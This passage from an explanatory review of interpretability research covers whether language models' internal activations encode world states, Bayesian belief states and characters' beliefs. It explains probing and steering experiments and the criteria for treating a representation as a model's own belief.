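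This is weak evidence that the activations have no advantage. Guessing among the six listed partners would be right 17% of the time, so neither decoder coped with the new wording. Still, anyone who claims an advantage has the burden of showing it. In a further test, six models had to follow a variable's value through a Python program. The probes again found the right value in many cases where the models got it wrong, but they never did better than the models' own scores.

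Editing a model's activations shows that the decoded information can affect its answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy on all test questions from 32% to 75%. Early in training, the same method slightly lowered accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At that stage, pushing towards the true answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's answer corrected 56. The early model could already be steered to the right answer, so much of the later gain may come from the probe becoming more accurate. These results don't show that the unedited model uses the same directions.

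Lepori and colleagues found a different kind of gap, in which the activations reflect a whole layout that the model can't use. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words on a hidden grid or line. For a grid, the prompt was a random walk between neighbouring words. After enough steps, words close together on the grid had similar activations, so the activations resembled a map of the grid.

Open-weight models could continue such a walk when the prompt ended partway through it. They did much worse when the walk was part of a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. Their activations during the walk reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

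In a harder task, the model saw examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two steps below", and had to apply it to a new word. On the 4×4 grid, the open-weight models got about 40% right for rules of one or two steps. For one-step rules, naming any neighbour seen in the walk would get 33%. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025 that reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay on a line but failed on grids. Gemini's errors disappeared when the prompt described the grid.

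Lepori and colleagues call the unused layouts "inert". They went unused partly because the layout was much fainter in the activations for the example words than in those for the walk, so it was largely missing where the model would have had to use it. It is also possible that the models never had a map in any useful sense. If a word's activations retain traces of the words just before it, which are always its neighbours in the layout, then neighbouring words will have similar activations on average even in a model that only tracks recent words.

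The models that Qin and colleagues tested used the relations in their prompts but mostly did not arrange them on a map. The models given random walks formed something like a map, but they mostly failed to use it. The prompts may explain much of this difference. "Alice has daughter Beth" states a link in words the model has seen in many other texts, whereas a model given a random walk has to infer both the links and the kind of space they form.

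## Beliefs: probabilities and what characters think

A prompt that says who lives where settles those facts. Often, though, the evidence leaves the state uncertain, or the question is what someone thinks the state is. Researchers use "belief" in both cases, for a probability distribution over the possible states of a hidden process and for what a character in a story takes to be true. Each kind of belief has its own constraints, so decoded beliefs can also be consistent or inconsistent.

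### Updating a probability

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints a 1 or a 0 at every step. It has an 80% chance of printing 1 in state A and a 30% chance in state B. After printing, it has a 90% chance of staying in its state and otherwise switches. An observer who sees only the digits has to infer the state. Mathematicians call such a machine a hidden Markov process.

Say the observer starts with even odds and the machine prints 1. Bayes' rule then gives a new belief in three steps:

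1. Multiply each probability by the chance of a 1 in that state: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B.
2. Divide by the total, 0.55, so that the two add up to one again: 0.727 and 0.273.
3. Allow for a possible switch. The probability of A is now 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682, and that of B is 0.318.

If the machine then prints 0, the probability of A falls to 0.404. If it had printed 0 and then 1, the probability would be 0.505, because the latest digit is stronger evidence of the current state than an earlier one.

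For any number of states, let η be the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ a table whose entries give the chance of printing x while moving from one state to another. The update is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

A belief state is legal if every probability lies between zero and one and they add up to one. This is a weak test, since any split between A and B passes. Bayes' rule is a much stricter test because it constrains how the probabilities change with new evidence, just as transition consistency constrains how a board changes with each move.

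### The shape of the beliefs

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state and the centre represents even odds. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, for which the beliefs that Bayes' rule can produce form a fractal within the triangle. They trained a small transformer to predict the process's next token and fitted a linear probe from its 64 activations to the correct probabilities. The decoded points formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training and also appeared in the 80% of the data they had withheld from the probe. When they assigned the correct beliefs to the wrong sequences, the probe put every point near the centre.

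The decoded probabilities always add up to one, whatever the activations contain, because the probe is an ordinary linear regression with a constant term, fitted to targets that add up to one. The evidence about the network therefore comes from where the points fall, not from the sum of the probabilities.

For Mess3, even that is less surprising than it looks in the picture. A linear function can recover the belief state from the correct next-token probabilities, so a network that predicts well almost has to encode it. The belief state isn't *emergent* in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms.

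A second process avoids this problem. It generates two random bits and then a third that depends on both, and many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished situations that call for the same immediate prediction, which is useful because they may call for different predictions later. But Shai and colleagues could decode these beliefs only from all the layers together.

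Their processes had three to five hidden states, and they made no edits to test whether the network used the beliefs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) made such edits in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers on the joint output of two small machines that each react to the other. Linear probes decoded the beliefs about both machines almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When they replaced the belief about one machine with the belief from another sequence, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. The method did not work for every process they tried.

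The network stored a separate belief about each machine. For five of these machines, separate beliefs need 40 dimensions, while a general distribution over all the combinations needs 59,048. Separate beliefs lose no information as long as the network sees everything the machines output, because the beliefs about the machines are then independent.

If some of the output is hidden, separate beliefs are no longer enough. Suppose two hidden coins are known to match, and each is heads with a probability of one half. A network that stored only those two probabilities would be right about each coin but would give a probability of one half to a mismatch, which is impossible. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one machine's output, the correct beliefs became linked in this way and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. In all ten comparisons, the networks' activations also spread over more dimensions.

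### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule works through a sequence one token at a time, but attention looks at all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer gets around this on Mess3. Its attention approximates the belief with a sum:

belief ≈ π + Σₛ [ Pr(current state | token s) − π ]

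Here π is the belief before any evidence. Each bracket is the correction to π from seeing one earlier token alone. A token's influence shrinks by a constant factor with each step back, and the attention weights in the trained network shrank at the predicted rate.

Each correction adds up to zero over the states, so the probabilities still add up to one, but the formula does not keep each probability between zero and one. The table shows the formula's results for the two-state machine when it prints only 1s.

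| 1s in a row | Probability of A, Bayes' rule | Probability of A, added corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 78% | 83% |
| 3 | 82% | 94% |
| 4 | 84% | 104% |

The sum treats every 1 as new evidence, although later 1s give little information to an observer who already favours A. After four 1s, the sum gives B a probability of −4%.

In the trained transformer, the activations just after attention matched the additive formula, not Bayes' rule. The rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, then brought them close to the Bayesian result. A probe placed just after attention would therefore find beliefs that violate Bayes' rule, even though the network's final beliefs are nearly correct. Similarly, early layers of Othello-GPT assign discs to the wrong player, and later layers correct this.

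The account also led to a prediction about attention heads. In some versions of Mess3, a token's influence changes sign with each step back, and a single head can't produce this because its attention weights are never negative. Transformers with one head did worse on these versions, and adding a second head solved the problem. The additive formula fits best when tokens are moderately informative about the state. Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full description of what the later step does.

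Larger networks can get very close to the correct probabilities. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared small transformers' predictions with exact Bayesian answers on tasks that were new in every sequence, so memorising could not help. The uncertainty in the networks' predictions was correct to within about a thousandth of a bit.

On one of these tasks, a network could match the Bayesian answer without doing Bayesian inference. The network sees pairs from a secret one-to-one matching of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After 15 pairs, the Bayesian answer gives each of the five unused outputs a probability of 20%. An ideal observer reaches this answer by ruling out most of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, but spreading the probability evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared gives the same result. Agarwal and colleagues set out to distinguish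 inference from heuristics, but the outputs on this task can't be used to tell them apart. Their hidden Markov task is better evidence because it has no simple shortcut like this.

### Poker and the hidden cards

Poker is a natural test of belief states because players know their own cards and have to guess the others. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They then probed the network for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, and for the player's chance of winning. Linear probes identified the rank about 80% of the time, and nonlinear probes about 98%. A nonlinear probe's estimates of the chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, so they account for about a third of the variation.

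The study did not decode the opponents' cards, so neither result is about them. The rank of a hand follows from cards that appear in the text, so it involves no uncertainty, and a nonlinear probe can compute much of it itself. The chance of winning does involve uncertainty, but if the simulations deal the opponents random cards, it too depends only on the visible cards and the number of players. Both readings were best in the earliest layers, where one would expect information about the input.

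Kamel and colleagues also found triangular patterns in the activations and suggest that these may resemble the belief triangles of Shai and colleagues. The resemblance is weak evidence because Kamel and colleagues had no independently computed belief states to compare the triangles with.

The study didn't test whether the decoded probabilities are consistent with each other, and one player's chance of winning isn't enough for such a test. With probes for the hidden cards, one could check that a card on the table has a probability of zero in every hand, that each card's probabilities across all hands add up to at most one, and that the card probabilities for each opponent's two-card hand add up to two. One could also check that the decoded chance of winning matches the chance computed from the decoded cards. This last check would be the most informative, because it compares two separate readings.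 The appendix proposes editing the decoded beliefs to steer the network's play, but the study reports no such edit.

### What a character saw

A character's belief should follow from what the character saw or heard, whether or not it matches the facts. Psychologists test children on this with stories in which something changes while a character isn't looking.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used such stories to probe Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows the story, and linear probes predict whether it is true and whether Noor believes it.

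Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. On most heads, they were no better than chance at predicting what the character believed, but on a group in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. These accuracies are for one statement at a time, so they don't measure how often the probes would attribute both the oat milk belief and the almond milk belief to Noor, or neither.

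The experimenters then pushed the activations in the direction that a probe associated with "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows how often the models chose the right belief from two options. The last column counts a story only if the model got both versions right.

| Model and edit | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both versions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
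| Mistral-7B, no edit | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no edit | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random edits had almost no effect, so the direction matters. The edit nearly doubled the share of stories where Mistral got both versions right, but hardly changed that share for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 27 percentage points when the character hadn't seen the change, but nearly all of that gain came in stories where it got the other version wrong. The edit seems mostly to have made DeepSeek more likely to attribute a false belief, whether or not the character had seen the change. Only the last column tests the constraint, because a model must take account of what the character saw to get both versions right reliably.

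The directions from this task also had some effect when Zhu and colleagues asked models to predict what a character would do next or to infer a belief from an action. But decoded beliefs of this kind seem fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that readings of the all-knowing view are fairly stable, while readings of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt.

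Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, tested the constraint more directly. In their texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The experimenters changed only which painter Carol saw. In three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the colour the model attributed to Carol's belief changed to match in about 99% of cases. The order of the two painters varied, so always naming the last colour mentioned would not have worked. When the text stated what someone believed, adding a sentence about what they saw changed the answer in at most 5% of cases.

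### Looking a belief up

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how larger models, mainly Llama-3-70B, arrive at such answers. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model appears to use two lookups:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as the one mentioned first or second, and stores the marks for Carla and the cup at the word "coffee". The question carries the same marks for Carla and the cup. Attention matches them and retrieves the mark of the drink, "second".
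2. It uses "second" to find the drink with that mark and retrieves the word "coffee".

To test this, the experimenters used another story in which the sentence about Carla and the cup comes first and the drink is tea. They copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. If the copied activations contain the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If they contain only the mark "first", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. Copying layers 34 to 52 gave "beer", and copying layers after 56 gave "tea". Copying the answer itself could not have produced "beer", so that result is strong evidence for the second lookup.

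If the text says that Carla can see Bob, a third lookup brings in what Bob did. The experimenters took a story in which one character can't see the other and copied in activations from a version in which that character can. Up to layer 23, copying only the activations for the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink. From about layer 31, copying only the activations for the question did so. In between, neither worked alone, but copying both did. That is what one would expect if the model matches a label in the question with a label in the sentence, so that replacing only one breaks the match.

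On this account, the model stores the parts of a belief and assembles them when asked, rather than keeping a finished list of what everyone believes. The models tracking the contents of boxes seemed to do the same. A probe for a full set of beliefs at the end of the story might therefore fail even if the model answers every question correctly. The experiments used 80 stories that the model got right, so they explain only its correct answers.

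Steele and colleagues found a similar division between storing and selecting. They used texts in which, for example, Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. A few directions in the model's activations controlled the colour in answers about Anna's belief, and controlled it almost as well in answers about the real colour. Another set of directions, at the end of the prompt, separates the two questions. Copying the activations along these directions from a text about a different object and colour switched the answer from the real colour to the one Anna believes, or the reverse, every time, and never brought in the colour from the other text. When they removed the belief directions from one model, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero.

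Yet a linear probe on the colour words perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones. The information it used was not in the directions that supply the model's answer, so someone who relied on the probe would have been wrong about where the model separates belief from reality.

### When a representation counts as the model's own belief

A model can track Anna's beliefs without sharing them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal representation counts as the model's own belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, don't work on language models. The representation should distinguish true sentences from false ones and help determine what the model writes.

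"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria. A belief-like representation should be accurate, so that it generally marks true sentences as true. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across different subjects. And the model should use it. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. Allowing for degrees seems right, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

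Coherence is attractive because one can test it without knowing the truth. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe with it. They took statements in pairs of which exactly one is true, and gave the probe no labels. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two statements in a pair, training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second stops the probe from always outputting one half. The hope was that a direction satisfying both would be the one the model uses to represent truth.

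Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many other features satisfy the same constraint. The statements "The cup is blue" and "The cup is not blue" in the text about Anna can serve as an example.

| Feature | "The cup is blue" | "The cup is not blue" | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anna believes it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The constraint can't favour one of these features over the other. The feature also doesn't have to be anyone's opinion. A probe could output 1 for the first statement of a pair if the pair is about a cup and 0 otherwise, output the opposite for the second statement, and still satisfy the constraint with no error. A linear probe can only find such a feature if the activations already contain it in a suitable form, so not every arbitrary feature is a risk in practice. Which of the remaining features the probe finds depends on what is prominent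 in the activations, not on the constraint.

Requiring the probe to respect the logical relations among statements with "and", "or" and "if" as well would help only a little. It would exclude the rule about cups, but not Anna's beliefs if they are consistent, nor the contents of a coherent novel. Ten independent facts can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, all of them logically consistent, and only one is correct.

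The other standards narrow the choice. Accuracy excludes a feature that tracks Anna's beliefs if the test includes enough statements she is wrong about, but it excludes one that tracks what most people would say only if the test also includes popular errors. Uniformity excludes a feature that matches the truth about cities but not about chemistry. Use excludes a feature that the model ignores, though showing this requires an edit. However, Steele and colleagues found that a model also uses Anna's beliefs when the question is about her.

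A model can represent and use a true sentence without believing it. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system can also have the same content as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument, and suppositions can be as consistent as beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) likewise holds that the standard of correctness that applies to a belief distinguishes it from other representations. Unlike a supposition, a belief is mistaken whenever it is false.
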